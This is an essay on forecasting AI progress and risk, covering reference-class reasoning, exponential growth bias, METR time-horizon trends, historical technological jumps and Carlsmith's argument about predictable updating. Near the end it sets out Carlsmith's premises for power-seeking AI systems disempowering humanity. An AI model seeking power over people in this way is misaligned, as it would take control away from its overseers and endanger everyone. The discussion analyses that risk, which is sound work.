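In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, the economist Robin Hanson chose a very different class, the occasions when the whole economy began to grow much faster. By his figures in Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2*, the growth rate rose about 250-fold with farming and about 60-fold with industry. The industrial economy has now doubled roughly as many times as the farming economy did before industry replaced it, so another jump could come this century if the pattern holds.

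In a passage quoted by Econlib (2008), Hanson estimates that after a jump of the same size, the world economy, which now doubles about every 15 years, would soon take between a week and a month to double. Dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives about three weeks and three months, so his range must rest on some further assumption. On either range, the economy would grow more in a year than it now does in several decades.

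Hanson's class contains two jumps, or perhaps up to four depending on how one counts, but Flyvbjerg's method needs at least 20 cases. The class also includes only innovations that changed the growth rate, and Hanson notes that fire, writing, computers and plastics did not. Someone who used the same history to estimate how often a great innovation changes the growth rate would therefore get a low number.

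AI could also be compared to the arrival of a more intelligent species. This comparison is alarming because humans have driven many other species to extinction, often without meaning to. Huemer finds a similar comparison reassuring, because people are far more intelligent than ants and have never tried to exterminate them. He concedes that people routinely kill other animals, but answers that designers should not model AI on the average human. People who agree on a comparison can still disagree about which of its features matter.

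Yudkowsky and Hanson argued on a mailing list in 2005 about how similar past cases must be to support an outside view, a forecast based on how such cases turned out. *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (Yudkowsky, 2005) maintained that the cases must be so alike that they are almost repeated draws from the same distribution. Yudkowsky thought nothing in the past was similar enough to AI to give an outside view of when it would arrive. He added that people who offered analogies tended to choose them after deciding what the answer should be. Hanson objected that the article they were discussing had set no such requirement.

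Yudkowsky's standard is too strict for most practical forecasting. No two railways are alike, yet planners forecast better with a reference class of 46 railways than with none. But his warning about choosing an analogy to suit the answer applies to both Huemer and Hanson, because neither has a large set of similar cases to limit the choice. In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, he also complained that people say "outside view" to end an argument, when only very strong evidence would justify ending it.

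Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, once admired the outside view but came to think the phrase did more harm than good. *Taboo "Outside View"* (Kokotajlo, 2021) lists things he had heard people call by that name, including extending a trend, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias, and dismissing an idea because it resembles science fiction. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses still involved a reference class. The experimental evidence for reference classes therefore gave unearned authority to methods that no one had tested in the same way. One well-known model of AI timelines appeared on both his list of outside views and his list of inside views.

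Kokotajlo wanted people to say which of these methods they were using. He did not object to the methods themselves, even the suspicion of weird ideas. By his standards, Huemer's advice to discount disaster predictions is bias correction, and Huemer gives no data on how large the discount should be. Hanson's argument is closer to an analogy, which Kokotajlo describes as a reference class with lower standards.

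Some readers defended the phrase "outside view". One pointed out that people also misuse words such as "truth" and "entropy", yet no one proposes giving them up. Another thought the two lists reflected a real difference, because people look for patterns when taking an outside view and for mechanisms when taking an inside view. Kokotajlo agreed that a milder version of his advice was sensible but stood by the original. A forecast based on 46 railways deserves more trust than one based on two economic revolutions, and calling both "the outside view" hides that difference.

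### Rules that are almost always right

Even a large and well-chosen class of similar cases can mislead people about rare events. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten essay *Heuristics That Almost Always Work* describes a security guard who stops checking noises because they have always turned out to be the wind. He is right 99.9% of the time but useless, because the owner is paying him to catch the other 0.1%. A futurist who dismisses every supposedly world-changing invention also has a superb record, but Alexander says a rock carved with "NOTHING EVER CHANGES OR IS INTERESTING" would do as well.

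He also describes how such people come to dominate a profession. On his imaginary island, a volcano has a one in 1,000 chance of erupting each year. Honest volcanologists sometimes raise false alarms, and the island's queens punish them. Others secretly follow a rule that the volcano never erupts, and the queens promote them because their predictions keep coming true. After 500 years, all the advisers follow the rule, and then the volcano erupts. A volcano with those odds has about a 61% chance of staying quiet for 500 years, so experience would probably give the queens no reason to doubt their advisers.

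Alexander worries more about false confidence than about the rule itself. Suppose someone is 99.9% sure that an invention won't change everything, then becomes 99.999% sure after consulting several experts who all agree. If the experts were only applying the same rule, their agreement added no evidence. Many of LEAP's low forecasters cited the same record of one solution in 25 years. Insofar as they relied on it, their agreement provided little more evidence than a single forecast.

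In *Rock is Strong*, Zvi Mowshowitz replied that a guard can keep the rule and still be useful, as long as he abandons it when he hears glass breaking. Mowshowitz also doubted that the futurist would have the best record. Strange things sometimes happen, and a forecaster who gave one almost no chance should then see their Brier score "explode". The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

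Mowshowitz is right that the futurist would lose, but a Brier score can't explode, because the maximum penalty for any one forecast is 1. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 predicted upheavals happen. A forecaster who gives each a 0.1% chance scores 0.00998, and a well-calibrated one who gives each 1% scores 0.00990, where lower is better. Hardly anyone would notice the difference, even though the first forecaster understated the danger tenfold. A logarithmic score, which penalises confident mistakes much more heavily, makes the first forecaster about 25% worse. So the futurist could keep his reputation for a long time if people judged him by the Brier score, the usual measure.

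Most inventions don't change everything, so someone who knows nothing else about a new one should expect it not to. A sceptic can add to this general rule by explaining what evidence would change their mind, or why this invention resembles the ones that disappointed.

### The record of inside views

Defenders of the outside view reply that inside views have a poor record too. Simon and Newell had inside-view reasons for their predictions, based on existing programs and the speed of research, but were off by decades. In the comments on *The Weak Inside View*, one defender pointed to Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. The commenter wrote that people who planned on their own theories of why computing would speed up or slow down had "come to grief", while people who just followed the graphs had succeeded.

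The commenter gave only two examples of failure. Following a graph also means extending a trend, which is different from reference class forecasting and in AI has often led to bolder forecasts than the doubters'. The transport projects are stronger evidence against inside views, because there are hundreds of them and planners made the same mistake for decades. But those planners were too optimistic about their own projects. Recent forecasters of AI benchmarks were mostly judging other people's work and expected too little progress, so the planners' mistakes are no reason to lower those forecasts further.

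Some inside views of AI have also done well. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that the methods then in use would not lead to general intelligence. The field mostly ignored him, but Muehlhauser found his criticisms largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. In 1961 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, suggested that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a new kind of computer, in which no single component had a simple function. That fairly describes the neural networks behind today's AI. Both men saw what Simon and Newell had missed without using a reference class, though the good arguments are easier to pick out now than they were then.

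The journalist Dylan Matthews changed his mind about a more recent group, people who staked their careers about a decade ago on AI becoming enormously important. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, he writes that he thought this was a bad bet at the time, and that it worked out better than he could have imagined. His examples include a co-founder of Anthropic and a founder of an AI safety organisation, who are easy to remember because they succeeded. A fair count would also include people who bet just as heavily on technologies that failed.

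Hassabis's prediction is easier to score. In January 2025 he gave a timescale of "a year or year and a half", which meant by about July 2026, and press reports later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. OpenAI solved it in September 2026, so he missed the date by about two months and was wrong about the company. At a rate of one solution every 25 years, the chance of any solution in those 18 months was about 6%.

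People who heard Hassabis in 2025 had reason to be wary. Railway promoters often have to compete for government money, and in a study of inaccurate traffic forecasts, "deliberately slanted" figures were a stated cause of the inaccuracy for 25% of rail projects and no road projects. AI companies compete for money as well. But the railway method also involves comparing a forecaster's earlier predictions with what happened, to judge how far to trust the forecaster. A doubter could have done this with Hassabis's earlier predictions about his own company's research, which are a closer reference class than 25 years of mathematics without capable AI.

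## Why fast or sudden change is hard to picture

Someone who forecasts AI from its own trend, rather than from reference classes, still has to work out where that trend leads. If an ability doubles every few months, it will grow far more than most people expect, even if the trend stays the same. If the trend breaks because progress speeds up or a new method appears, even a perfect extrapolation will be wrong. Psychologists have studied how people misjudge growth since the 1970s. Breaks are harder to study because a forecaster who misses one may have had no way to see it coming.

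### Growth by a constant factor

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate quantities that grow by a constant factor each period. In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people the early values of a pollution index that grew this way and asked them to estimate its 1979 value by intuition. Ninety percent gave less than half the correct figure.

*Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* (Wagenaar and Timmers, 1978) describes such answers with a simple formula. If the true series multiplies by e^b at each step, people continue it as if it multiplied by αe^(βb), where α is 1 or a little more and β is typically below 0.2. In the series 3, 7, 20, 55, 148, b is 1, so each number is about 2.7 times the last. Five steps later the series reaches about 22,000. Someone with an α of 1 and a β of 0.2 would multiply by only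 1.22 at each step and answer about 400. As the title implies, seeing more of the series did not improve the answers.

A low answer can be reasonable, because pollution can't grow 2.7-fold a year for long and some participants may have expected the growth to slow. But people make the same error with money, where the terms of a loan or a savings account fix the growth rate. The economists Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman reported in 2009 that people underestimate both the future value of savings and the interest rate implied by a loan's repayments. The households most prone to these errors borrowed more and saved less.

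People judge exponential growth more accurately when it is presented as a shrinking quantity. Population growth, for example, can be shown as a decline in land per person. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (Timmers and Wagenaar, 1977), people shown decreasing series made considerably smaller errors, and about a quarter of those who worked from numbers rather than graphs answered correctly.

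### Whether teaching or reframing helps

*Intuition and exponential growth* reports an experiment in which people estimated how far a COVID-19 outbreak of 974 cases would spread in 30 days. At 26% growth a day, the answer is about a million. The median estimate was 15,000, and the researchers classed 90% of participants as biased. Another group was told that cases doubled every three days, which is the same growth rate. Their median estimate was 256,000, and 67% were classed as biased. When growth was slower, at 9% a day, describing it by doubling time cut the biased share from 65% to 41%.

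People were even worse at judging what slowing the outbreak would achieve. Cutting daily growth from 26% to 9% would prevent about 986,000 cases, but the median estimate was 8,600. Their earlier mistakes alone don't explain this. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* reports a related experiment in which between 66% and 76% of participants gave a smaller answer than the difference between their own two forecasts.

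A direct warning can help. In studies of Americans in late March 2020, the psychologist Joris Lammers and his colleagues told people to avoid the bias, which raised their estimates of the virus's growth and their support for social distancing.

Logarithmic graphs, on which exponential growth is a straight line, help with prediction but cause other mistakes. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, 122 people extended epidemic curves, and they underestimated growth most on ordinary scales and when the epidemic was further along. In *Is my visualization better than yours?*, people read ordinary graphs well, with about 90% correct on the first three questions, but about 40% went wrong when comparing how fast two curves would grow. People with logarithmic graphs did better on that comparison but worse at reading the graphs, and they overestimated growth on another question.

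The evidence on whether tools and training help is mixed. Economists offered people a spreadsheet for solving exponential-growth problems. People were willing to pay $4.59 for it on average, but it didn't improve their answers. In another experiment, people with more mathematical education did no better than others before a lesson on exponential growth, but they learned more from it.

### The panel's time-horizon forecasts

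AI offers a test of how experts handle exponential growth. METR measures AI systems by their time horizon, which is the length of task a system can complete at a stated success rate, with length measured by how long a skilled person takes. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks, mostly in software, and records their times. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task. The 80% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 80%. The horizon measures task difficulty rather than the agent's working time, since agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do.

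When the LEAP panel's survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% horizon on record was 1.5 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 hours and the median member of the public 3 hours. There were 255 days left in the year, so a horizon that doubles every T days would reach 1.5 × 2^(255/T) hours.

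| Doubling time | Where it comes from | 80% horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | Trend from 2019, published March 2025 | 3.4 hours |
| 131 days | Trend since 2023, published January 2026 | 5.8 hours |
| 89 days | Trend since 2024, published January 2026 | 11 hours |
| 3.6 months | Published November 2026 | about 7.5 hours |

METR calculated the January figures for the 50% horizon, but it describes the 50% and 80% trends as very similar.

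The experts' median almost exactly matches a seven-month doubling time. If they used that rate, they understood exponential growth but relied on an old figure. Faster rates were already public, since METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had come out in January. But in that update, changing the set of tasks had shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, even though the AI systems hadn't changed. A forecaster could therefore reasonably have preferred the longer-term trend.

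But exponential growth bias could have produced the same number. At the 131-day rate, the horizon was growing by about 0.24 hours a month in April. Someone who added that amount every month would reach 3.5 hours by the end of the year. The median alone doesn't show whether experts extended an old rate correctly or extended a new one in a straight line.

The panel's longer forecast looks more like the bias. The organisers asked when AI would achieve 80% success on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. But if the horizon grew from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in 2026 and kept growing by the same factor, it would reach eight hours in September 2027. Even linear growth would get it there in 2028. So either the experts expected progress to slow sharply, or they lost track of the growth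 over the longer period. Some of the gap may arise because the medians can come from different people, and because "or more" makes the question a little harder.

On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. That was already above the public's median forecast for the end of the year. METR doesn't test every model, and a test usually takes at least a week or two, so the 1.5-hour starting point may have understated what AI could already do.

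In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported the 3.6-month doubling time and horizons of up to 27 hours. Those horizons are for 50% success on a new and harder set of tasks, so they don't settle the panel's question. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives a rough answer. It takes 80% horizons estimated from a general index of AI ability and compares them with how AI performs on real work inside two companies. Naam's ratios imply estimated horizons of about nine hours for OpenAI and six for Google. If these are right, the experts' median was about half the true figure or less.

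Naam, a technology writer, argues instead that AI can do much less in real research than the benchmark estimates suggest. He puts the 80% horizon for such work at about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine minutes inside Google, 33 and 41 times shorter than the estimates. Real tasks are messier than METR's, and specialists can do some of METR's tasks up to ten times faster than the people METR timed. A 33-fold gap is only five doublings, which would take 18 months at the November rate. But Naam says that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend would predict. If he is right, people who use METR's curve to forecast what AI can do at work are extrapolating the wrong measure, even if their arithmetic is correct.

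### When the rate itself changes

A fall in the doubling time from seven months to 3.6 is a change in trend. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, describes trying to allow for one. In January 2026 the longest 50% horizon was about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and she raised her median forecast to 24 because progress might have sped up. Within weeks METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Cotra decided her forecast had been much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours instead.

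In November, METR reported 27 hours, close to her original guess of 24. She may still have been right to revise it, because her new guess was for tasks like those in the old set, and a model's horizon on those could be much longer than on the new ones. But she revised it largely because of one measurement, whose 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and someone who has just underestimated a trend can easily overcorrect.

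The size of the speed-up is also uncertain. METR estimates that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its earlier rate, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR warned that the index behind this estimate covers tasks that are easy to check, and that the earlier rate may have been unusually slow. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, where companies can check answers automatically and train on the results. Other abilities may not have sped up as much.

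### Judging by what comes to mind

People often judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Yudkowsky describes a study in which people thought accidents killed as many people as disease, although disease killed about 16 times as many. In a follow-up, such errors correlated closely with how often two newspapers reported each cause of death (0.85 and 0.89).

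People have no examples of an event that has never happened, which helps explain why those living on flood plains prepare only for losses as large as recent ones. The geographer Robert Kates, who studied them in 1962, called them "very much prisoners of their experience". Many refused flood insurance even when subsidies priced it far below what the risk justified.

Protection against small floods can increase total losses. Burton and colleagues reported in 1978 that after dams and levees made floods rarer, people took fewer precautions. The floods that still came did so much more damage that the average yearly loss rose. Similarly, someone whose worst experience of AI is a chatbot's wrong answer may treat that as the limit of what AI can do, and may feel safer as companies fix such errors. The flood studies make this plausible but don't test it, and films about rogue machines counter the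 effect by giving people examples of more dangerous AI.

In a 2007 essay, Yudkowsky discussed the absurdity heuristic, a related habit of judging a claim improbable because it clashes with how the world normally looks. A person can easily picture a machine that designs its own successor and still reject the idea for this reason. The heuristic is usually right, since most claims that sound absurd are false. It is least reliable for claims that the world will stop looking normal, because true and false ones sound equally strange beforehand.

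### Two dismissals of atomic energy

Experts can dismiss a technology confidently, as some did with atomic energy. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". In 1945 Admiral William Leahy told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off, saying he spoke as an expert in explosives.

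Leahy's expertise was in chemical explosives, a different kind of weapon. Over roughly a thousand years, these explosives had improved from about half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to about twice. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. The history of explosives gave no sign that such a jump was possible, but Leahy could have asked physicists whether it was.

Rutherford had a better argument. In the experiments of his day, most particles fired at a nucleus missed, so every method he knew used far more energy than it released. His mistake was to conclude that no method would ever work because no known method did. The physicist Leo Szilard read a report of the speech and soon thought of a chain reaction, in which each split nucleus would set off others. Some LEAP panellists reasoned similarly to Rutherford when they doubted that existing kinds of AI could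 produce the new concepts that a Millennium proof would need.

People repeat these stories because the doubters turned out to be wrong, so the stories can't show how often such doubters are wrong. Most physicists dismissed cold fusion, the 1989 claim by two chemists that they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature. The physicists were right, but few people collect their remarks. Rutherford and Leahy were also talking about the same technology, which produced one of the most extreme jumps on record.

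### How often technologies have jumped

A better approach is to look for sudden jumps across many technologies. AI Impacts (2015), a research group that studies the future of AI, began such a search and eventually covered 37 trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. It measured each jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. For ten jumps, the answer was clearly more than a century. These included the first nuclear weapons, the first transatlantic telegraph and the first intercontinental missile. For another five, it was between ten and a hundred years.

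These figures overstate how common jumps are. The researchers chose trends that they thought might contain one, so the group describes the result as a loose upper bound on the frequency in similar trends. AI Impacts (2019), its account of the method, says the cases are probably heavily skewed towards large jumps. A separate count, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. Its author guessed that about a third of these, or 8% of the 50, would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, and suspected that even this was too high.

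That 8% is the chance of finding a jump somewhere in a technology's history, which may span centuries, so the chance in any one year is much lower. Without a specific reason to expect a sudden jump in AI, a sceptic can fairly treat one as unlikely. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that helped start the current boom in AI, was only a few years ahead of a short earlier trend. But the count doesn't justify dismissing a jump as absurd, and it isn't evidence against very fast steady growth, which could take AI just as far within a few years.

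Whether something counts as a jump depends on the curve people compare it with. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Compared with steady growth in the size of British warships, it was about 400 years early. But warship growth had been accelerating, along a curve that pointed to infinitely large ships in the late 1860s, and on that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. Ships then stopped following the curve. The *Great Eastern* ran at a loss for years, and about forty years passed before anyone built a larger ship. This is a reason for caution about expecting AI progress to keep accelerating. METR found that, through March 2025, steady exponential growth fitted its time-horizon data much better than a curve that heads to infinity by a fixed date, as the warship curve did.

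Some jumps come from gradual progress that crosses a threshold. Aeroplanes became faster for years after 1903, but none had the range to cross the Atlantic nonstop until 1919. The first to do so averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Crossing times alone would have shown decades of slow improvement and then a leap, which someone following the range and speed of aeroplanes could have predicted. Solving a Millennium problem is a similar threshold, because AI could have become steadily better at mathematics for years without solving one. But the underlying ability may have jumped as well, given the "step change" that OpenAI noticed before the Navier–Stokes proof.

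## Why evidence people expected still changes their minds

People can forecast AI's progress correctly and still find that a new system changes their minds. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), Carlsmith describes how people often become much more worried that AI will cause an existential catastrophe after they try a new model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, and find it better than the previous ones. Their worry makes sense if they didn't expect AI to improve so soon, or if other news surprised them, such as experts signing open letters and quitting their jobs. But Carlsmith grew more worried too, even though he had worked on AI risk for more than five years and had expected language models to improve fast.

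He thinks people in his position should have worried more beforehand. Someone who is confident that a much better model is coming, and knows it will alarm them, already has most of the reason to be alarmed.

### Head and gut

Carlsmith explains the pattern by distinguishing the head from the gut. The head holds the beliefs a person would state and defend, and the gut is what they feel and expect without thinking. When he first heard about AI risk, at a picnic in 2013, he laughed and asked whether it was like the film *I, Robot*. He later came to take the arguments seriously, but the danger did not feel real. Nuclear war made him think of charred cities and starvation, and engineered diseases of sores and body bags. For AI he had only "nano-bots", which he wasn't good at imagining. When he asked someone at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre, how to picture AI killing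 people, they suggested "whirling knives".

At the time he took his lack of feeling as a sign that the arguments might be wrong. He still thinks people should pay attention to such a mismatch, partly because those who urge others to ignore their instincts are sometimes trying to get past useful defences. But he came to trust gut feelings less about AI, because feelings often lag behind what people know. Young men who enlist at the start of a war might say they expect the trenches to be dreadful and some of their friends to die, yet they set out excited and feel the horror only at the front. Everyone knows they will die, but many people take it in only when a doctor shows them a scan. Their earlier lack of dread was not evidence that they were safe in either case. Katja Grace, who led the survey of AI researchers, compares calling AI risk abstract to calling the Second World War abstract in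 1935.

Carlsmith found the same lag in his own reactions to AI. He had used Siri, Apple's voice assistant, and could easily have imagined a cleverer version. Yet when a better AI first answered him in a human-sounding voice, he felt that he had learned something. He wasn't confused, since his beliefs explained the voice perfectly well, but it surprised him anyway. He calls this "noticing your non-confusion", a phrase he got from Trevor Levin. He also had a nightmare about the launch of a new AI that wrote each guest a message showing impossibly detailed knowledge of them. In the dream he thought, "it's just like they said", where "they" presumably meant the people who worry about AI, including Carlsmith himself.

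These are one man's recollections, written after GPT-4 came out, and he may remember expecting more than he did. His 2021 estimate of the risk is better evidence because he published it at the time.

### What feelings respond to

Psychologists draw a similar distinction. *Risk Perception and Affect* (2006) contrasts "risk as feelings", people's instinctive reactions to danger, with "risk as analysis", which relies on logic and scientific deliberation. Judging a risk by how it feels is known as the affect heuristic. *Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) draws on clinical and physiological research to show that people's emotional reactions to a risk often differ from their own assessment of it. This supports Carlsmith's claim that head and gut can disagree, but it doesn't show which of them is right about AI.

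Superintelligence may also feel unreal because of psychological distance. An event can seem far from a person's own here and now because it lies in the future, would happen somewhere else or to other people, or is unlikely. The psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman proposed that people think about distant events in general terms and about near ones in concrete detail. If they are right, using a new model could make the danger feel more concrete even to someone who learned nothing new about how likely it is.

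Research on how people learn about odds is harder to fit to Carlsmith's account. In principle, people can learn the same thing about a risk from a description, such as a leaflet listing a drug's side effects, or from experience, such as trying out new software. But Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig report in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* that people who read the odds tend to choose as if rare events were more likely than they are, while people who learn from experience tend to choose as if they were less likely. One reason is that small samples often contain no rare events. If a gamble loses one time in 20, someone who tries it ten times has a 60% chance of never seeing a loss.

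Most people have had many conversations with AI and experienced no catastrophes, so they may give catastrophe too little weight. But they have also read about it, and reading about a rare event has the opposite effect. Hertwig and Erev (2009) note in *The description–experience gap in risky choice* that the evidence that people overweight rare events comes mainly from studies in which people read about them. Someone who reads that AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone might therefore give that 1% too much weight.

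Neither effect explains why a new model would alarm people who expected it. Using GPT-4 gave them experience of AI capabilities they already thought likely, but not of a catastrophe. The experiments also mostly involve gambles with known odds and modest stakes, and they measure people's choices, which can differ from their beliefs.

### The rule for expected evidence

Probability theory limits how much an expected event should change anyone's mind. A consistent reasoner's current confidence in a claim equals the average confidence they expect to have after seeing new evidence, a rule Yudkowsky named in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007).

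The proof takes two steps. Let H be a claim, such as "AI will cause an existential catastrophe", and let E be something a person might observe. If H is true, it is true either along with E or without it, so:

P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E)

The probability of H and E together is the probability of E multiplied by the probability of H given E, written P(H | E). Rewriting both terms this way gives:

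P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

The right-hand side is the average of the two credences the person could end up with, weighted by how likely each one is.

Even specialists get this wrong. For Bayesian Spectacles' *A Brief Test of Your Bayesian Intuition*, a statistician asked colleagues to imagine being unsure of a trial's chance of success, with their beliefs centred on 50%. The question was what they would expect to believe, on average, after running two trials. Most expected one success and one failure, so they thought they would end up more confident that the chance is near 50%. In fact, their average belief afterwards is exactly the one they started with.

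Carlsmith applies the rule to GPT-6, which came out after he wrote. Suppose someone thinks it 80% likely that GPT-6 will be "scary smart", and would put the chance of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Before seeing GPT-6, they should then put the chance of catastrophe at 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%.

Now suppose the same person answers without imagining the model clearly. They guess 20% if GPT-6 is scary smart and 10% if it isn't. Since they think it's 80% likely to be scary smart, their overall estimate is 18%. When the model arrives, it frightens them and they say 50%. A consistent person would have started at 42% and risen only to 50%, because they were already fairly sure the model would be frightening.

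Someone could exploit this inconsistency by offering the person a bet. The person agrees today that if GPT-6 is scary smart, they will sell for $30 a ticket that pays $100 in a catastrophe. They now put the chance of catastrophe at 20%, which makes the ticket worth $20 to them, so $30 seems like a good price. But if GPT-6 does turn out to be scary smart, they will value the ticket at $50 and still have to sell it for $30. No one could collect on a real bet about human extinction, but the example shows that the person's judgments contradict each other.

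If a person thinks an event has probability q, seeing it happen can multiply their credence in a claim by at most 1/q. Someone who gives a claim 18% today and expects a model with 80% probability can therefore reach at most 18/80, or 22.5%, when the model arrives. If their credence would rise further, their judgments are inconsistent, but this doesn't show which one is wrong. They could restore consistency by raising today's figure, by raising it less when the model arrives, or by admitting that they never really expected the model.

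### Carlsmith's own estimate

Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake himself. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he estimated the chance that AI systems seeking power would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He considered systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as research or persuasion, make plans, and understand what they could do with power over people. He split the argument into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

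| Premise, by 2070 | Probability if the earlier premises are true | Implied chance of catastrophe once this and all earlier premises are known to be true |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 8% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 10% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 25% |
| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do great damage | 65% | 38% |
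| Humanity permanently loses power to them | 40% | 95% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives 5.1%, which Carlsmith rounded to 5%. The last column divides that product by the chance that all the premises up to that row are true. The first row implies that if he learned that people could build such systems, he should put the chance of a catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 8%. But on reflection, he expected to be more than "8% scared" of machines that could outdo humans at science, strategy and persuasion. By May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

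His gut may not have been the only cause of the low number. Eli, who reviewed the 2021 report, argued in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that the way Carlsmith had broken down the risk might lead him and his readers to underestimate it. Carlsmith had similarly warned that people may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so each extra premise lowers the total. Someone who never goes above 90% can't get past 53% with six premises, however strong the argument. Catastrophe could also happen if one of the premises is false. But he also noted that using fewer premises can hide how many things have to be true at once.

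The check in the first row works regardless of what caused the error. A person asks how worried they would be if the systems they expect had already arrived, then checks whether their current estimate allows for that much worry.

### How far a credence can grow

The rule also implies that a consistent reasoner should think there is at most a 1/k chance that their credence in a claim will ever grow k-fold. For example, they should give at most a 50% chance that it will ever double and at most a 10% chance that it will ever rise tenfold.

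To see why, suppose a person starts with credence p and stops looking at evidence if their credence ever reaches k × p. Let q be the chance that this happens. Their average credence stays the same at every step, so it is still p when they finish. Their credence is at least k × p in the cases where they stopped early, and at least zero in the others. So p is at least q × k × p, which means q is at most 1/k.

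This is a special case of a theorem Jean Ville published in 1939. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) gives the general form: if a quantity is never negative and its expected value never rises, the chance that it ever reaches u is at most its starting value divided by u. *Bits per Spike as a Betting Game* (2026) applies it to a gambler's wealth. In a fair game, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of becoming 20 times richer, however long they play.

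Someone who gives a low estimate of AI risk should therefore also be confident that they will never come to hold a much higher one. Carlsmith's extreme example comes from the philosopher David Thorstad, who put the risk at 0.00002%, or one in five million. Someone with that estimate should think they have at most a one in 10,000 chance of ever raising it to 0.2%, and at most a one in 50,000 chance of ever raising it to 1%. If they think GPT-6 is more likely than not to be very impressive, seeing that it is should less than double their estimate.

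The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 experiment were much less extreme. Someone who shares their median estimate of a 0.12% chance of catastrophe can consistently allow at most a 12% chance that their estimate will one day reach 1%. The median sceptic was also 90% sure that AI would surpass humans at most economic work by 2100. Anyone who holds both views must expect that, when such AI arrives, they will on average still put the chance of catastrophe at no more than about 1 in 750. The sceptics may well believe this, since many of them expected humans to remain in charge for centuries. When Carlsmith considered his own numbers, he found that he did not believe the equivalent implication.

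The bound also applies to people who are waiting for specific evidence. Suppose someone puts the probability of catastrophe below one in 1,000, but would raise it above 1% if a leading journal such as *Nature* published the argument. If they think there is a 10% chance of such a paper, that chance alone should put their estimate above one in 1,000 today.

People who are nearly certain of catastrophe face the same limit. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99.99% gives survival a 0.01% chance, so they should think there is at most a 1% chance that any discovery, treaty or run of good luck will ever lower their estimate of catastrophe to 99%.

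### When people can predict which way they will move

The rule fixes only the average of the possible changes in a person's belief, so people can follow it and still predict which way new evidence will probably move them. Abram Demski makes this point in *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2019), which says it is a mistake to think, as people often do, that anyone who can predict the direction should already have moved.

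Carlsmith's example is someone who is 99% sure that Donald Trump has won an election and is about to read the result. There is a 99% chance that their confidence will rise to 100% and a 1% chance that it will fall to zero. They can't move to 100% before reading the result because the small but likely rise is balanced by the large but unlikely fall.

In many cases, people should expect to become more confident of what they already believe. Someone who thinks a candidate will probably win the election should also think the candidate will probably do well in the next debate. By the same reasoning, someone who thinks AI catastrophe is unlikely should usually expect to worry less as the years pass, perhaps because AI progress slows or because methods for understanding what AI systems are doing improve. Carlsmith wishes he had asked himself in 2021 whether he really expected to worry less. A sceptic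 who expects to grow more worried has reason to reconsider their estimate.

That sceptic may still be consistent, as an example from Grace shows. Someone travelling down a river in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, a sign after the first mile will say so. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill them, so their chance of dying is 0.8 × 10%, or 8%. They have an 80% chance of passing the first mile without seeing a sign, which would raise their estimate to 10%. So they can predict that they will probably become more worried about something that probably won't happen.

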